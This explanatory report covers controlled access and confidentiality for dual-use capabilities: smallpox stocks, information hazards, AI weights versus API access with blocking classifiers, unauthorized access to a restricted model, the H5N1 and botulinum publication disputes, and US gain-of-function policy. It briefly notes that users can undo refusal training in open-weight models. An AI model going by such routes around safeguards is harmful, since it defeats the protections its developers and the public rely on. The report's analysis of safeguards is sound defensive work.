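# Controlled access and confidentiality for dual-use AI capabilities

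## What controlled access and confidentiality mean

Some materials, knowledge and tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. A virologist needs a dangerous virus to test a drug against it, and someone with bad intentions could release the same virus. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and those who want to break into it. People who hold dual-use items restrict them in two ways. Controlled access means letting only approved people use a material, dataset or model, under set conditions. Confidentiality means keeping an item, its details or its existence secret from outsiders.

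*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, describes a hypothetical developer whose model can find complex vulnerabilities in code. If the developer releases the model to everyone, attackers get it too. If the developer refuses everyone, defenders can't use it, while a determined attacker may still steal a model, build one, or use a freely available model that is slightly less capable than the best. The report proposes "differential access", in which vetted security researchers and open-source programmers get the model first and use the head start to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. This seems sensible, but it only works if the developer can keep everyone else out in the meantime, which involves several different tasks.

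### Four things a holder can guard

A holder can guard the object itself, the information needed to make it, its use, and the fact that it exists. For a pathogen, the object is a sample in a freezer, and the information is a genetic sequence and laboratory know-how. For an AI model, the object is the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and the information is the training methods, code and data. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer.

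Smallpox shows how much controlled access and confidentiality can differ. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to hold variola, the virus that causes the disease: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both every two years. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), successive inspections found the stocks secure. A WHO team that visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction.

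Controls on information about the smallpox virus have not held. By 2016, WHO's member states were discussing how someone could in principle recreate the virus from public information, without a sample, and WHO updated its rules on use in response. Any research with live virus needs WHO's permission and must take place in the maximum-containment laboratory of one of the two repositories. Nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA, and no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome.

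A dangerous sample can also exist without the people responsible for controlling it knowing. In 2014, staff preparing a laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, for a move found old vials labelled "variola" in an unused part of a storage room. CIDRAP News' *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab* reports that they apparently dated from the 1950s. There were 16 vials, and WHO reports that six held live virus. Officials found no sign that anyone had been exposed. Nothing had gone wrong at the authorised repositories in Atlanta and Novosibirsk, but the virus had been in a third place for decades and inspectors did not know to look there.

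Anthropic offers its AI model Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, but the model's existence leaked in March 2026 and access to it leaked in April. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic told reporters that it had no indication of any effect on its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By that account, the model's weights did not leak.

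Which guard fails matters because some failures are much easier to repair than others. A developer can close an account, and officials could destroy the Bethesda vials in front of witnesses because a vial is in only one place. But once a sequence has been published or a file copied, nobody can destroy every copy.

### Information hazards

Science depends on sharing information, but sharing can also create risks. The standard vocabulary for these risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but his definition excludes it.

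Three of Bostrom's categories matter most here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a capable team that learns something is possible may work out how to do it. This is the best reason for keeping a capability's existence secret, since demonstrating it raises the odds that someone else will try to reproduce it and succeed. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that anyone could look up. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and public discussion of the most potent ones shortens that search. Regulators face the same problem, because a precise list of what is too dangerous to share also shows adversaries what to look for.

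The same paper contains much of the case against secrecy. Clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy can also serve the people who administer it. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, writing about national security secrecy, on insiders whose power comes mainly from access to classified information. Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large and ignorance has its own dangers. The paper catalogues hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are. It gives a holder reasons to consider withholding something but no method for deciding whether to do so.

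### Weights, interfaces and structured access

An AI developer has an option that the author of a scientific paper lacks, and it depends on where the weights are.

If the developer publishes a model's weights, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers can do some work that is impossible without the weights. But the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a user or take the model back, and users can often easily undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight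 AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model's weights.

The alternative is to keep the weights and offer an application programming interface, or API. The user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider, and the user receives only the answer. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can add a blocking classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's system. Its classifier assesses an answer together with the conversation that produced it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Checking every exchange thoroughly would take too much computation, so the system runs its most demanding checks only on exchanges that a first screening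 has flagged. The designers also have to limit false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake.

The general arrangement got its name from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A trained model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

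The argument for doing this rests on a claim about "how-to" information. A holder of plain facts can release some and keep others. With instructions or software, Shevlane argues, no partial release gives people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Some users could then do nothing with it, while others found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. Holders also cannot take information back once they release it, and recipients can pass it on.

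Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with a model. For example, a developer who wants to prevent its use for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or making their own. They include security against theft and caps on the number of requests, since a user with enough of the model's answers can train a new model on them (distillation). The principle is older than AI chatbots. Companies that print DNA to order screen what customers ask for, so customers can use the machine only within limits.

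Shevlane addresses the criticism that controlled access concentrates power in the developer's hands. One reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Another is that publishing a model doesn't really distribute power either, because it lets each user do as they like without giving them a say over what others do. Shevlane points out that making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power of arrest. This second reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the developer should be the one deciding. The first reply has to justify that, and it succeeds only where somebody outside the company actually sets or checks the rules.

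### The parts of an access regime

Whatever the capability, a regime that controls access to it has much the same parts.

Controlled access starts with scope, or what the rules apply to. WHO's 20% limit on the smallpox genome is unusually precise. Rules can also cover an activity, as when the United States reviews gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Scope is harder to define for AI models because the same skill serves attack and defence, and because other people may extend a model after its release. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers estimate both what a model can do today and what others could build on it.

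Risk tiers apply the strictest rules to the most dangerous items. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers for AI. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously; users would have to register for research and experimentation models; and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, for vetted purposes. *Asymmetry by Design* also proposes three levels (promote access, manage access and deny by default), but access depends on the user as well as the model. Defenders qualify if they are important to society's security and can handle the tool safely. At the strictest level, a government or developer might keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks for others as a service, so that defenders get the findings without access to the model.

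Vetting checks a person's or organisation's identity, legitimacy and purpose before access begins. Conditions of use then define what an approved user may do. Shevlane reports that when OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 language models through an API, it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam), and those it would judge case by case (writing social media posts). Conditions can also cover the room in which the work happens, as they do for smallpox.

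Monitoring checks whether users keep to the conditions. WHO's inspectors visit every two years, whereas an AI developer can log every request. Logging gives far more information but also raises a question about users' privacy.

Revocation means withdrawing access. The top tier of *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes powers to slow, patch or retire a model as well as to cut users off. All of these depend on the developer still having the only copy. For smallpox, the ultimate revocation would be destroying the remaining stocks. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, agreed to that in principle long ago, but WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* notes that in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping them for research, with another review by 2029.

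Penalties are the last part and often the weakest. WHO issues recommendations and relies on member states to write them into their guidelines or laws. An AI company acting alone can enforce its contract and close accounts, but that probably does little to deter someone who can come back under another name.

### Four tests of a restriction

How well a restriction works comes down to coverage, leakage, duration and cost to legitimate users.

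Coverage concerns what falls outside the rules altogether, as the Bethesda vials did. Other smallpox stocks may exist too. In CIDRAP News' *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm says it is very possible that the virus is in other hands, particularly in North Korea. That is one expert's belief, and part of the problem is that it is hard to confirm or refute. In AI, the most common gap is a comparable model from a developer who applies no restrictions.

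Leakage is unauthorized access where the rules do apply, such as the forum members' access to Mythos. The number of intruders is a poor measure of leakage, because one person with a plan to misuse the model could have mattered more than that whole group, which reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity at all. An absence of recorded leaks may also mean only that monitoring was weak.

Duration is how long the restriction matters, usually until outsiders can get the same capability another way. AISI has measured this for hacking skills. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had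 been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026. Bostrom raised a related worry about military research. If a country can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its rival's level, inventing new generations faster may just speed up both sides.

The burden on legitimate users is the easiest of the four to overlook, because people who never got access leave little trace. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that developers often decide on access by looking at possible misuse, without considering which defenders could safely have the tool. Blocking classifiers add a smaller, daily burden when they stop harmless questions. Under the approach *Asymmetry by Design* proposes, small businesses and others with little security expertise would also tend to miss out on the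 riskier models. Its partial remedy is to favour defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers, so that a firm that would never qualify for a model can still run software checked with it.

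## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the withheld botulinum sequence

Scientists normally publish their methods in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the work. Twice in the early 2010s, people tried to withhold part of a finished paper because someone might repeat the work to cause harm. A US advisory board wanted to cut the methods from two bird flu studies, but both came out in full about six months later. In 2013 the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence, which stayed unpublished for fourteen months.

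### The ferret studies

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed many of those it does infect. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, and some respected virologists thought it never would. The answer affected how much governments should spend on preparing for such spread.

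In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made this question a research priority. NIH then funded two groups to study it, one under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. The panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one of its members recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface". The groups used ferrets as a stand-in for people, and each produced a virus that could pass between the animals through the air. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

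The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. The board was created in the years after the anthrax letters of 2001, when scientists wanted to show that they could police sensitive research themselves. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power to stop or change a paper. It also had little practice. Harris (2016) found that the government sent it only six manuscripts in more than a decade, including these two.

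Eight board members received the papers by courier on 12 October, with orders to destroy them after reading. The whole board later joined the discussion, and on 21 November it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the recommendation on as a non-binding request.

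The board feared that the full details would help a person, organisation or government make similar viruses for harmful purposes. Its members judged that this potential harm exceeded the benefits of publication, as they explained in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). One member, Michael Osterholm, kept saying "You can't unring a bell" to stress that nobody could take the work back once it was published. Another, Arturo Casadevall, at first worried that redaction was a slippery slope, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. The board also feared that published methods would draw more laboratories to these viruses and make an accident more likely, Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

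Redacting the papers could not remove the modified viruses already stored in laboratory freezers. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible, and on work with the viruses they had already modified. The pause lasted about a year and gave time for discussion, but someone still had to decide who could read the papers.

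### Why the need-to-know plan failed

The board had never meant to hide the details from everyone. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, told AFP (2011) that any legitimate researcher with suitable credentials and a need for the full text would get it. The two journals agreed in principle to redact the papers, provided the government set up a way to give such researchers the full text.

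No such system existed. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one. He says he told the board this, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's chair, said that working out distribution was "not our job" (both men spoke to *Nature* for an article reprinted as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*). The board therefore recommended a restriction but left the hardest part of it to others, who had not started work on it.

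It was also unclear who had the right to decide who could read the papers. Most of the human deaths had been in Asia and the Middle East, and Fouchier and Osterhaus, in *The fight over flu* (2012), asked whether a US board would now decide which foreign scientists and health officials could see the results. Steinbruner, writing alongside them, wanted WHO to decide, much as it oversees smallpox research. Approved experts would read the papers only on screen, and a database would record who had seen them. He didn't want national security officials to dominate the process because he expected them to vet people by citizenship, which could exclude experts from the countries where a pandemic was most likely to start. His plan seems better than anything the US government had, but a committee with binding powers required the agreement of many governments, and the papers were already awaiting publication.

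WHO brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Their report lists the issues a restricted release would have to settle, including who would qualify for access, who would govern it, and how to send the text securely and keep it confidential. They saw no practical way to do all this in the time available. They also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details, since the methods were not new. The group preferred publication in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Flu researchers had an obvious interest in that outcome, but US officials soon ran into the same practical problems.

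Export law made redaction harder. US rules exempt "fundamental research" from export licences, but only if scientists ordinarily publish and share the results widely. Redacting a paper could therefore forfeit the exemption, and the authors might then need a licence to send the missing part to a colleague abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* adds that sharing the information with a foreign scientist inside the United States also counts as an export. Many of the people who needed the details worked in other countries, so restricting the text would have made it legally harder to send to them. Harris is less concerned, arguing that a licence application is at least an orderly way to decide who should receive dangerous information. That may be right for a handful of recipients, but it looks much less workable for a worldwide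 surveillance network.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle to setting up a system quickly. He was presumably worried that a foreign ministry or state laboratory with the full text might have to release it to anyone who filed a request. A single recipient subject to such a law could then defeat the restriction.

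Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share flu samples and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as the United States keeping the results for itself. If such countries stopped sending samples, every country would have less warning of a pandemic.

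The manuscripts had already circulated. The journals' editors and referees had read them before the board, which had 22 voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Scientific American that many flu scientists had seen the results and that it was "utterly futile" to discuss restricting them. But Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, reported that only a select group outside the two teams had read drafts. There seems to be no full count of readers, which makes further copying harder to control. Even on Cohen's account, the group included dozens of people, and Fouchier had described his main finding at a conference.

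### The reversal

Secrecy also made the risk harder to judge. Newspapers had called it a "doomsday virus", and Fouchier had told *Science* that it was probably among the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. But on 29 February 2012 he told a public meeting in Washington that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and that it spread less well than seasonal flu. Cohen noted that this account conflicted with what Fouchier had reportedly said in Malta, and that outsiders could hardly tell which data were new because so few people could read the manuscripts. *Science* contacted seven board members, who all said their initial reaction was that the new account did not change their views.

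The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both sides. The majority thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted its benefit, because wild viruses might evolve along other routes and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

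By the time of the vote, Collins had explained the obstacles to selective release, and members understood that they could choose only between full publication and none. The 12 votes therefore don't show that the board found the details harmless. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Osterholm complained that the meeting was stacked in favour of publication (Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). He had a point about the process, since members had little time to assess data that nobody had peer reviewed. The department accepted the new advice, and the journals published the two studies in full in May and June.

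Unlike the board, the Dutch government could require an export licence, and it told Fouchier that he needed one before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He said he was prepared to publish without one (Scudellari, in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*), but then applied and got it. Without it, he could have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court on principle, since European Union rules exempt fundamental research. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in July 2015, without settling whether the work had needed a licence. In any case, the requirement came too late to keep the information in the Netherlands, because an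 earlier version of the paper had been in the United States since the previous autumn.

### Withhold or publish?

The best argument for withholding the details came from Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, where H5N1 first infected people. In *The fight over flu*, he accepted that censorship would not stop a determined state or individual from making such a virus, but he thought it would buy time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. Meanwhile, the heads of public health laboratories in WHO's network would sign a confidentiality agreement and learn which genetic changes to look for. This plan addresses much of the case for publication, but it needs the same distribution system that nobody could build in time. Without that system, withholding the details from attackers also kept them from the people who monitor outbreaks.

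Fouchier thought that terrorists had far easier options than modifying bird flu, and he may have been right about most terrorists. But the board was also worried about governments. Even a small chance of a pandemic can outweigh a modest improvement in surveillance, though nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance or the improvement.

Both sides agreed that the argument came at a very bad time. NIH had funded the work, the teams had finished it, and one team had announced it before anyone responsible for security saw it. Harris lists many points before publication at which such results can get out, from grant proposals to emails and conference talks. Journals are also a weak final check. In a 2011 survey she cites, only 11 of 127 life science editors had any experience of reviewing papers for biosecurity, and a smallpox manuscript that one journal rejected on biosecurity grounds was published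 elsewhere.

In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for such risks in the projects they fund, and in 2014 it paused funding for some experiments of this kind. Earlier review would probably have caught the ferret studies, because their stated aim was to find out whether the virus could become more transmissible. Such review helps less when a result is unexpected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a pest-control project that produced a mousepox virus able to defeat vaccination.

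### The botulinum sequence

Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, at the California Department of Public Health, diagnose infant botulism from stool samples. In a sample from one sick baby, they found what appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They called it type H and reported that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it. No funding agency could have reviewed this in advance, because nobody had set out to make anything.

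The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin in October 2013 without the toxin's genetic sequence, at the authors' request. The plan was to keep the sequence secret until somebody had developed an effective antitoxin (CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*). This restriction had a lot in its favour because the discoverers wanted it, they held the strain, and there was a clear condition for ending it.

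Other scientists, including Fouchier, objected. In Scientific American he argued that the team should have waited for the antitoxin and then published everything at once. Laboratories elsewhere could not use the partial papers to recognise the new strain. The California department replied that even a little information was important for diagnosing and treating botulism.

The department also drew criticism for not sharing the strain and sequence with other laboratories sooner. CDC scientists eventually tested the toxin and found that the antitoxin already in the US stockpile protected mice against it (NPR (2014)), so the original reason for secrecy, that no treatment worked, was wrong. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. One of the researchers told CIDRAP that the military antitoxin used in California might have been weaker, but called this a guess. A later review, *Novel Botulinum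 Neurotoxins*, still describes the existing antitoxins as much less efficient against this toxin than against the familiar ones.

Caution was reasonable when only the California results were available, but withholding the material from other laboratories delayed the test that would have shown how much caution the toxin required. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that the decision to withhold may have increased the overall risk. One possible reason is Bostrom's attention hazard, since the secrecy made news and spread the word that a poison without a treatment existed.

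Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration and a colleague in Germany published the sequence on 11 December 2014 in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). They knew of the CDC's results, but apparently no journal had yet published evidence that the existing antitoxins worked. The California team published a complete genome of the strain in August 2021 and still called the toxin type H.

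## United States review of gain-of-function research

The bird flu dispute showed how hard it is to restrict an experiment's results once the work is finished. Since then, the US government has tried to identify dangerous experiments earlier, when scientists apply for funding. Its main concern has been gain-of-function research. Much of this work poses no special danger, so each policy has had to define the part that does, and the definitions have changed several times. In July 2026 the government went beyond review and announced that it would not fund the most dangerous experiments at all.

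### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two reasons for the pause were the bird flu papers and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. Although the pause applied to only three kinds of virus, it was hard to tell which work it covered. One NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were covered, then had to write to some of them again to clarify which work it meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) could not establish with certainty which of the 36 projects on the initial list stopped.

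In January 2017 OSTP issued guidance, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), that allowed agencies to fund such work again once they had a review process. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own version that December, and no other department followed. Under P3CO, when a funding agency such as NIH could reasonably expect proposed work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, it referred the proposal to a departmental panel. The panel considered the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely.

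OSTP published a replacement in May 2024 that merged P3CO with older policies on dual-use research. Its Category 1 covered dual-use research on a wider range of agents than before, and both the research institution and the funding agency would review this work. Its Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which could also need approval from the agency's parent department. In a newspaper essay summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters called these the clearest rules in the world for this kind of science, but wanted Congress to extend them to private research.

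The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the White House ordered OSTP, in Executive Order 14292, to revise or replace it within 120 days. By then universities had prepared to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). OSTP's replacement was due by 2 September 2025. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late.

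The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, and in June 2025 it set out how it would suspend or end existing projects. The following month the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the government had suspended dozens of grants, some for research that scientists had long considered essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

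### What the 2026 policy prohibits

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund research on a biological agent if it meets both parts of a test. First, the research must aim at, produce or carry a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules)
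2. weakening the body's immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's effect on it
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. bringing back an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The consequences can also include an information hazard, so an experiment could meet this condition because of what readers might do with the results, even if the agent never left the laboratory.

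The ferret studies would almost certainly fail this test. Many other projects would be harder to classify, because the policy has a separate category for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a federal review. This category covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it technically possible yet highly unlikely. The policy never defines the "substantial risk" that makes a project ineligible for funding. A scientist therefore has to distinguish a non-trivial likelihood from a substantial risk, and that judgment determines whether the project goes to review or gets no federal money.

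Earlier policies on dual-use research relied on lists of named agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift to judging research by its potential consequences. This makes sense because a list can't name a pathogen that nobody has made yet, but it also means that many more scientists have to make that judgment. The definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment.

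The policy describes the prohibited work as research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells readers to weigh possible contributions to vaccines and treatments against the harm. It does not indicate how much benefit would be enough.

### One proposal, step by step

In an invented example, a veterinary scientist at a university wants to know why a vaccine against a common sheep virus works on most farms but fails on a few. One of her planned experiments might produce a form of the virus that the vaccine doesn't stop.

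Before applying for a federal grant, the researcher must decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. The virus doesn't infect people, but a vaccine-resistant form could seriously damage farming, so she declares the project potentially dangerous. Her university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

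The funding agency checks her answer. If it is interested in the project, she and the committee must prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments to exclude any dangerous gain-of-function research, so better locks and safety equipment alone would not be enough. She might drop the experiment that worries the committee and compare existing samples from the farms instead. The policy's wording is confusing because it allows agencies to fund potentially dangerous work after review, but its definition of a mitigation plan rules out using the plan to permit such work.

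The agency sends the plan to an "independent third-party review body", a single federal body that serves every funding agency. It should finish its review within 90 calendar days where practicable, or 30 days for an expedited review in an emergency or a case critical to national security. Its members will include officials and experts in fields ranging from microbiology and veterinary medicine to law enforcement. The body is independent in that its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a board to vote on whether an agency could fund a project.

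Suppose the agency funds the sheep study. The university committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. In the second year, an unexpected result suggests that she has made a vaccine-resistant virus after all. If the work may now meet the definition of prohibited research, she must stop immediately and notify the university official, the committee and the agency within 24 hours. This duty is sensible because a review of the original proposal could easily have missed a surprise like the mousepox result.

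A scientist who fails to recognise the danger in her research, or who recognises it and does not report it, could lose her grant and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Her university could face the same penalties. Grant terms will also make compliance material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained dishonestly.

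### When the scientist answers no

The detailed review depends on the scientist's first answer. If she had attested that her project had no such potential, she would not have had to write the risk assessment, and the federal body would not normally have examined her plans.

A negative answer is subject to some checks. The university must confirm that the scientist has classified the project correctly, and agency staff must look for dangerous projects that applicants have missed. The federal review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Audits will catch plainly false answers much better than doubtful ones, because the auditor has to use the same vague definitions as the scientist.

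Starting with the scientist is reasonable because she usually understands the experiment best and will be the first to see a strange result. But she also wants the grant, and declaring the project means more paperwork and possibly a three-month wait. The penalties create the opposite incentive. A cautious university could protect itself by telling its staff to declare anything doubtful, but this might overwhelm the federal body with harmless projects.

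The body could easily have a lot to review. NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that between late 2017 and mid-2024 NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the older dual-use policies. Those policies named 15 agents and toxins. The new definition covers far more, although most work with them will presumably not meet its other criteria.

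### The continuing suspension

The government announced this system before it was ready. Counting from the date on the policy, agencies have 90 days (until 18 October 2026) to create the federal review body and 120 days (until 17 November 2026) to issue instructions to research institutions, though a more general provision gives departments 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to publish their own implementation guidance. Universities have 180 days to appoint their committees and officials.

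Potentially dangerous work stays suspended until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspension covers projects that NIH flagged under its 2025 notices. Neither the review body nor the guidance seems to have been publicly announced by early December 2026. A scientist whose project NIH paused in summer 2025 may therefore have waited well over a year with no body able to decide whether the project was acceptable.

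A temporary halt is easier to defend when it is short and reviewers are ready to decide which projects can resume. Here, the suspension covers projects that may prove acceptable as well as those that may end up prohibited. It prevents some risky work in the meantime, but the harm to legitimate research grows with every month of delay.

### What earlier reviews achieved

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH referred only four projects for departmental review under P3CO between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. In two cases, the review panel recommended changes even though it found no feasible, less risky way to answer the scientists' question.

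It is much less clear whether the panel saw the right projects. Supporters of the older policies cite the small number of relevant projects as evidence that existing oversight was enough. But in 2023 GAO found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which decided whether an agency referred a proposal, could be interpreted subjectively and inconsistently. The department therefore could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should (Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). GAO recommended a clearer standard, which the department had still not adopted by December 2025.

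Some of the missing cases also have an innocent explanation. At the NIH institute that funds most of this work, a committee decides whether a proposal needs departmental review. If it does, the applicants can go through with the review, remove the part that triggered it, or submit something else. If a scientist removes a dangerous experiment at this point, the proposal isn't counted among the four reviewed. The low total could mean that P3CO discouraged risky proposals, that it missed them, or that there were few to begin with. The published figures are not enough to determine which.

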